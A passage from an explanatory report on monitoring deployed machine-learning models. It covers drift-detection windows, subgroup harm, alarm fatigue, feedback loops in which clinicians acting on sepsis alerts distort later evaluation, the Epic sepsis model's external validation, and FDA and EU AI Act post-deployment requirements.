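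Schirmer and colleagues designed this alarm for models that keep adapting to new inputs. For these models, the condition held most of the time, and the alarm did not go off on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. For a fixed model under severe noise, the condition failed throughout. A lender with a fixed loan model therefore has little reason to rely on the good results, and it can't check the condition without labels.

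The same label-free monitor raised no alarm in the CIFAR-10 test reported in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns large pretrained models for tables of data, combines two signals. One detects a shift, the other uses the model's confidence to estimate the harm, and an alarm requires both. The second signal can only remove alarms, but it may remove correct ones, because a low estimate of harm can mean that nothing is wrong or that the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

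### Sudden breaks and slow declines

A monitor's window is the number of recent cases it averages. The table compares a short and a long window at the lender's normal error rate of 10%.

| | Window of 20 loans | Window of 1,470 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Warns at | 5 errors | 11.3% errors |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 5% |
| Detection rate at 12% error | 8% | 80% |
| Jump to 30% error | detects 76% of the time after 20 loans | passes the cut-off after about 95 loans |

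The short window suits an abrupt break, such as a failed join. The long window dilutes such a break with old, normal loans, but only it can detect a small, lasting rise. The lender can run both if it divides its permitted false alarms between them.

Detecting a slow decline also requires a fixed reference. If the error starts at 10% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it reaches 14% after 40 weeks, although no week looks different from the one before. A monitor that compares each month only with the previous one would miss the rise.

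Old data can also slow down monitors that have no fixed window. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) tested conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence much like the betting test described earlier. It placed up to 8,000 clean photographs before damaged ones, and the standard versions took longer to react to the damage when more clean photographs came first. The paper's own detector reacted about equally fast in each case.

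Changes that come and go are even harder to detect. In a test reported in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), gradual changes lowered the detection rate by a few percentage points, while recurring ones lowered it from 86% to 70%.

### When the average hides the harm

Suppose that 4% of the lender's borrowers are farm workers, and that the model's error on them rises from 10% to 40% after a change in how farms pay wages. If nothing else changes, the overall error rises to 11.2%, which is within the lender's tolerance. If the error on everyone else falls to 9%, the overall error is 10.2%, and the harm to farm workers is barely visible in it.

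Even without that improvement, the lender would need about 4,000 labelled loans, or 40 weeks, to detect the rise in the overall error. It could instead test farm workers separately and warn if 4 or more of 13 answers are wrong. That rule has a 3% false-alarm rate and an 83% detection rate, and the lender would need about 325 loans to get 13 farm workers.

The lender may not know in advance which group to watch. If it tests 50 groups of this size, it should expect one or two false alarms each time. To keep the overall risk at 5%, it can allow each group a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It would then raise an alarm at 9 errors in 27 answers, which takes about 675 loans. That is still far quicker than waiting for the average to move, but groups much smaller than 4% would take correspondingly longer.

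In experiments, standard detectors are also weak at detecting drift in small subgroups. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) adds noise to one subgroup of an artificial dataset and finds that common detectors detect this only when the subgroup is a large part of the data. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) compares DDM, ADWIN and a similar detector with DriftInspector, which tracks performance in many subgroups. All four were nearly perfect when the affected subgroup made up 10% or more of the data, but DriftInspector did better than the others when the subgroup was smaller.

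The method by Amoukou and colleagues can help with some subgroups. In one experiment, their image model was known to do badly on blond men, and the second model's flags revealed the problem when pictures of blond men became more common. But the second model learns which groups were difficult in the past, so it would not flag farm workers, on whom the loan model used to do well.

### Alarm fatigue

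People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. In the interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), engineers who discussed data errors complained most often about alerts that went off while the model was working adequately. Some teams silenced alerts, which could hide a real loss of performance. New staff dreaded their on-call shifts, which lasted 7 or 14 days. One company was building a model to predict, from past behaviour, which alerts engineers would act on.

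A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), adds that experienced engineers preferred to filter alerts themselves rather than receive fewer. They knew the usual pattern of false alarms and could learn from a change in it.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners and heard similar complaints about noisy alerts and thresholds that were hard to set. Only about a third answered the question about difficulties, so the survey doesn't show how common alarm fatigue is. Responding to a warning also takes time. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week.

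Because of alarm fatigue, staff can find fewer bad inputs with a sensitive monitor than with a strict one. In the earlier table, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces 590 flags per 10,000 inputs. If staff have time to check only 200 and pick them at random, they find about 32 bad inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they can check all 182 flags and find 83 bad inputs.

Evidence from working systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluate their method or tool in live use, and 45 include no formal evaluation. The review lists badly set thresholds as a cause of alert fatigue, but finds that researchers rarely measure how monitoring affects the people who do it.

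### What the operator has to decide

An operator can set a meaningful threshold only after choosing a tolerance and deciding how harmful delays and false alarms are. The tolerance comes first because it determines which alarms are false and how many labels the monitor needs. For example, a lender that will not tolerate even a one-point rise needs 5,730 labels to detect one reliably.

The costs of delay and of false alarms then determine the alarm limit. The CUSUM chart described earlier detects a rise in the error from 10% to 20% after about 32 loans with a limit of 2, and after about 75 with a limit of 4. The table shows the total cost of delay and false alarms over 10,000 loans, assuming that one such rise occurs in that span and that investigating a false alarm costs 20.

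| Alarm limit | False alarms | Total if an error costs 10 | Total if an error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 1,140 | 4,310 |
| 4 | 5 | 180 | 7,610 |

The lender, whose errors cost 10, should choose the higher limit. A hospital whose errors cost 1,000 should choose the lower one and accept 56 false alarms, provided that its staff will still investigate the last of them. (Late labels add the same delay to both rows.)

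The operator also has to choose what kind of limit to set on false alarms. *WATCH* (2025) compares the delays of different monitors only when they have the same kind of limit, either a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm or an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the second kind where a late warning does much more harm than a false one, because a monitor that is allowed occasional false alarms can react sooner.

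Somebody also has to decide what happens after an alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises recent label-free detectors, including the one by Amoukou and colleagues, for leaving this out. The decision affects where to set the alarm threshold, because a false alarm that sends 50 loans to a second reader is far less disruptive than one that shuts the model down.

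## What happens once people act on predictions and warnings?

A warning helps only if somebody responds to it, but the response also changes the outcomes later used to check the model. This happens in hospitals with models that predict sepsis. Doctors who receive a warning treat the patient early, and sometimes the sepsis never develops. The hospital's records then show a warning without sepsis, which looks like a false alarm.

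Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and 100 of the 200 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Treatment prevents 40 of these cases. Sepsis also develops in 20 of the 800 patients the model did not flag.

| | Without early treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sepsis | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged, no sepsis | 100 | 140 |
| Not flagged, sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| Precision (flagged patients who develop sepsis) | 50% | 30% |
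| Sepsis cases that the model flagged | 83% | 75% |

Both measures have dropped even though the model is as good as it was in testing, and better treatment would lower them further. If doctors prevented 90 of the 100 cases, the recorded precision would be 5%. A monitor based on real outcomes would raise a false alarm, even if its designers had carefully controlled for chance.

The opposite mistake, reading a rise in precision as an improvement, is more dangerous. If doctors stop responding to alerts because of alarm fatigue, 40 more patients develop sepsis and the recorded precision rises from 30% back to 50%.

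Retraining on these records makes things worse. The 40 patients whom treatment saved now have the label "no sepsis", so the new model learns that patients like the flagged ones have a 30% risk. If the hospital sends alerts only above 40%, doctors no longer get alerts for such patients. They then stop treating them early, and all 100 cases occur. At the next retraining, the model would learn from those cases and the alerts would return.

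Researchers use the term performativity for a concept shift that a model causes when people act on its predictions, so that the same inputs now lead to a different outcome. This can also make the model look better than it is. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, give the example of a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. If emergency doctors see a high score and readmit those patients more readily, the prediction helps cause the readmissions. They add that doctors may consult a model only for difficult cases, which makes it look worse than it would on all patients.

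Performance estimates made without labels avoid the problem only at first. If the hospital calibrated the model on records from before the alerts began, the model's average confidence still gives the correct precision for untreated patients, 50%. Once the hospital recalibrates on newer records, the bias in those records makes the estimate biased too.

### Modelling who gets treated

One remedy is to use the untreated patients to estimate what would have happened without treatment. These patients are not typical, so the hospital has to weight them. Suppose 100 of the 200 flagged patients are sicker and 100 are milder, and doctors treat most of the sicker group.

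| | Sicker | Milder |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of sepsis without treatment | 70% | 30% |
| Patients left untreated | 10 | 50 |
| Sepsis cases among them | 7 | 15 |
| Number of patients each one represents | 10 | 2 |
| Weighted cases | 70 | 30 |

Among the untreated patients, 22 of 60 (37%) develop sepsis. With the weights, the estimate is 100 of 200, the correct 50%.

The estimate depends on two assumptions. First, the hospital must have a record of everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome. If a doctor treats someone because the patient looks grey, and nobody writes that down, the weights are wrong. Second, doctors must leave some patients of every kind untreated. Feng and colleagues point out that a more accurate model is more likely to break the second assumption, presumably because doctors who trust it treat nearly everyone it flags. Even when both assumptions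 hold, the estimate is noisy, since one more or one fewer case among the ten untreated sicker patients would move it by five percentage points.

Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, built six monitors to deal with this problem, using three criteria and two sources of data. Their model predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, and the treatment is an early follow-up appointment. The table shows what each monitor needs.

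| What the monitor checks | Ordinary records | Randomised treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct predictions | Both assumptions, and a trial period to learn whom doctors treat | Each patient has some chance of either option |
| The same share within chosen groups | As above | As above |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Only the first assumption | Neither assumption |

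The simulations covered 12 versions of a sudden change in risk after 500 patients and limited false alarms to 10% over 4,000 patients. The third criterion was consistently the most sensitive, and it worked about equally well with ordinary records. But its result is harder to interpret, and an alarm may only mean that the model was never well calibrated.

The comparison also included an ordinary monitor that ignored the effect of treatment, and its results were erratic. When risk changed for every patient, it was the fastest to detect the change, but partly for the wrong reason, since its measure of precision had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In other versions it was among the slowest.

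All of this comes from simulations in which the researchers knew how treatment worked. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same reservation about causal monitoring in general, saying that it works only if one can identify the model's causal effect from the available data. The survey also lists CB-PDD, a method intended to tell whether a model or something else caused a shift.

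### Watching only the untreated

A simpler approach is to monitor only the untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment has not altered. This can mislead, as with the 37% in the example, because untreated patients are usually at lower risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the approach can still work if the monitor compares patients with the same predicted risk.

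They give two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would develop the illness without treatment. Untreated patients with a predicted risk of 70% then develop it as often as everyone with that predicted risk would if untreated. The second allows a bias as long as it stays constant. Suppose the illness rate among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 70% is always five percentage points lower than the whole group's would be without treatment. If the untreated patients' rate rises from 65% to 75%, the whole group's rate without treatment has also risen by ten points, because the bias cancels out.

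Their monitor is a version of CUSUM that recalculates its alarm limit as patients arrive, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. They tested how doctors' trust in the model affects it:

- With no trust, treatment had nothing to do with the prediction.
- With calibrated trust, doctors treated 70% of patients who had a predicted risk of 70%, and so on.
- With too much trust, they treated nearly everyone above a risk of 50% and hardly anyone below it.

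Trust made little difference when risk changed at both ends of the scale. When risk changed mainly for the patients at highest risk, too much trust delayed the alarm substantially, because almost none of those patients remained untreated. A hospital can therefore learn least about the patients for whom it most wants accurate predictions.

The second condition can also fail just as the model gets worse. If doctors sense the decline and start to rely on their own judgement, the bias changes when the monitor requires it to stay constant. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, this cut the monitor's power to detect the decline by 30%.

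Further runs used models that keep retraining on untreated patients. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed a lot, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. When it changed less, the monitor raised no alarm in more than half of the runs, often because retraining had already repaired the model. A late or missing alarm may therefore mean that retraining is working. With no change, the false-alarm rate was close to the target for a simple regression model but 19% for gradient-boosted trees, a more complex model that retraining did not keep perfectly calibrated. The hospital also has to keep the data for retraining separate from the data for monitoring.

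Feng and colleagues tried the method on hospital records, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The monitor raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for the version that was never retrained, while a version that kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

### Withholding some alerts

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by withholding alerts for a random sample of flagged patients. This works like the lender's random audit, but it risks patients' health instead of money.

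In the worked example, early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of every 200 flagged patients, or 20%. If doctors treat early only after an alert, a hospital can measure the model's precision to within about ten percentage points by withholding 100 alerts, but about 20 of those patients will develop sepsis that early treatment could have prevented. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve that. The case for withholding alerts is much stronger when the outcome is milder or nobody knows whether the treatment works.

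Withholding also doesn't always produce faster warnings. In the 2023 simulations, follow-up appointments were the rarer option, so random assignment gave them to more patients. This sped up detection when risk changed among patients with an appointment, but slowed it when risk changed among those without one.

Hospitals more often withhold every alert for a while before launch. In such a silent trial, the model makes live predictions, but no doctor sees them, so they cannot affect treatment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes one by Kwong and colleagues in which a model's performance deteriorated markedly in its first silent trial. A silent trial gives clean labels and does not harm patients by taking away alerts they would otherwise have had. But labels collected after the alerts begin are no longer clean, and the trial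 cannot show how doctors will respond to the alerts.

### Judging by what happens to patients

The fourth remedy is to measure whether patients do better with the model, rather than how accurate it is. Suppose a hospital introduces alerts, based on a model's score, that warn staff when a patient may be about to get much worse. Among high-risk patients, 20% died in the year before the alerts were introduced and 16% in the year after. If the alerts caused the whole difference, they saved one life for every 25 high-risk patients.

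If a model predicts that patients will die and staff respond by preventing some of those deaths, its precision falls, and it looks worse by the usual measures despite having helped. Measuring patient outcomes avoids this problem, and outcomes matter more to the hospital than precision does.

However, a before-and-after comparison cannot show what caused the change. The hospital may have hired more nurses or improved its intensive care in the same period. If it introduced the alerts after an unusually bad year, deaths would probably have fallen anyway.

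The group of high-risk patients may also have changed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 such patients (20%) died before the alerts were introduced. If staff later took more measurements, the score might also have picked out 400 milder patients, 6% of whom died. The death rate in the larger group would then be 16%, even if the alerts had saved no one. Comparing the two percentages alone cannot rule this out. A stronger design would introduce the alerts on randomly chosen wards first and compare those wards with the others over the same months.

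It is also hard to tell from outcomes which part of the system is working. Deaths could fall because nurses check on patients more often after any alert, even an inaccurate one. If deaths rise again, the hospital has to find out whether the model, the treatment or the staff's response has changed.

Patient outcomes and doctors' behaviour can support each other as evidence that a warning system helps. Feng and colleagues describe TREWS, a sepsis warning system that researchers found reduced deaths and organ failure in hospital. Doctors also ordered antibiotics sooner and more often, which is how one would expect such a system to help. Their willingness to use the alerts depended on their earlier experience with them, so the effect may change over time even if the model doesn't.

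### The Epic sepsis model

A one-off study revealed the best-known failure of a hospital model by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records.

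Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that after an alert, a patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, compared with about 14 if they chose stays at random.

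Successful treatment, as in the worked example, is hardly a plausible explanation for such a low figure. For the true precision to be 50%, doctors would have had to prevent about three-quarters of the sepsis among flagged patients.

A later study of 77,582 patients by Kamran and colleagues, summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, tested whether the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was lower still for predictions made before the first sign of treatment, the only ones that could have given doctors new information. Doctors' actions can also affect the predictions. When a doctor orders a blood culture or antibiotics, that action can enter the patient's record, and a model may appear to predict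 an illness that the doctor already suspects.

Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's performance also varied among the nine hospitals studied in one network. The study's researchers suggested that sepsis models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill.

Epic has since replaced the model. It began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before Wong and colleagues published, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. The company argued that each hospital chooses its own alert threshold, and that one of the critical studies had used a higher threshold than most of its customers do, which delays alerts. Epic's point about timing is fair, but lowering the threshold also produces more false alerts.

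In a meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools, which TechTarget reported on in April 2026, researchers found large differences between studies and advised hospitals to adapt the models and thresholds to their own patients. Epic replied that most of those studies concerned its first models, that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to local conditions, and that independent researchers had validated it at four health systems in a 2026 paper in *JAMA Network Open*. In the same journal, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) found that a sepsis model gave some advance warning, but that its many false positives might limit its use unless hospitals chose the threshold carefully. The 2021 figures therefore no longer describe what Epic sells, but it is not clear that the problem of too many false alerts has been solved.

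### What monitors in live use have caught

El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only a few studies that monitored a clinical model in live or nearly live use. Most came from radiology, and all the settings they name are in wealthy countries or China. These are the most concrete cases:

| Study | What the monitor found | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues, 2026 | Images failed to reach the software correctly, and the software itself sometimes failed | Changed the routing rules, fixed faults and replaced a model |
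| Rohren and colleagues, 2025 | False positives varied with the make of scanner and with image artefacts | Had reviewers adjudicate the disputed results |
| Thomas and colleagues, 2023 | Staff looked for missed cases through second readings by consultants and patients who came back | Traced the causes and compared software versions |
| Schinkel and colleagues, 2023 | Performance stayed stable as the clinical context changed | Used the results to decide whether the model needed recalibration |

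Simple data-integrity checks should find the failures in the first row. Cook and colleagues tracked how often people used the software, whether images reached it, and what users complained about. A monitor that measured only accuracy on received images could have missed images that never reached the software.

Rohren and colleagues also recorded a probable case of automation bias, in which a person accepts a program's answer against the evidence. If a doctor copies the model's mistake, a monitor that treats the doctor's report as the true label will count the mistake as a correct answer. Second readings help only if the second reader doesn't see the model's answer first.

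Schinkel and colleagues monitored their model in real time but kept its outputs from the doctors, so its predictions could not affect the outcomes. That makes their finding of stable performance easier to trust, but the finding applies to a model that nobody was yet acting on.

The review also covers a study by Kim and colleagues on the problem in the worked example. They showed that feedback can make a successful model appear to get worse, and that a monitor that accounts for this can prevent harmful retraining. El Arab and colleagues class the study as methods research, not as evidence from live care.

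None of these studies shows that monitoring improves patients' health. El Arab and colleagues found no trial that compared hospitals or wards with and without a monitor. They left out regulators' databases and suppliers' reports, which may record other failures.

Yesil (2026) writes in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies found none that reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. The article doesn't name the review's authors or journal, so readers can't check how they chose the studies or what counted as a formal mechanism. Its evidence also doesn't establish its conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", since a hospital may have a mechanism that a paper about the model doesn't mention. The consultants' second readings in the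 study by Thomas and colleagues are one example of clinicians checking a model in use.

The general picture is probably still right. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that hospitals rarely have money to do it. El Arab and colleagues cite a study by Hwang and colleagues that found large differences in how hospitals monitor models after launch. A hospital without analysts or linked records could buy the same model as a large teaching hospital but have no way to notice a fault that the larger hospital could detect.

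### What regulators ask for

The FDA has begun to look for ways to measure how medical AI performs in use. It has described its work on real-world performance and asked organisations how they evaluate devices after deployment, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical device safety, announced in November 2026 that the agency had contracted it to help develop an evaluation framework. Its president, Marcus Schabacker, said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable. Hospitals do not yet have a finished method to follow. Change control plans, described earlier, are narrower and cover the updates a manufacturer intends to make.

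ECRI now also accepts reports about AI through its network for reporting medical device problems, and it has received the first ones. Such reports work well for sudden, visible failures. A doctor is much less likely to report that a model's precision has slipped from 50% to 45%, because nobody can see that in a single patient.

Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide in advance who may override a device, who may suspend it across a unit, and who decides when it is safe to switch back on. He doubts that requiring a clinician to look at each X-ray offers much protection by itself. The hospital has to know what the clinician should check and how often they catch a serious error, so it has to monitor the fallback as well as the model.

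A model approved for sale still needs these safeguards. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, warns that approval may reveal little about how well a model is calibrated for a particular hospital's patients. The review also lists as an open question which measurements should trigger action. AEGIS tries to answer that question with explicit thresholds.

The EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a plan drawn up beforehand, and to report serious incidents. Organisations that use such a system will also have to monitor it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027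 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for uses that the Act lists, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy, so it would apply to the lender's model in Europe. The second is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, the Act also requires the provider to reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. A sepsis model that retrains every night on the hospital's records would be a clear case. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that stays fixed until its developers retrain it once a year, although the 40 patients whom treatment saved would bias that model in the same way.
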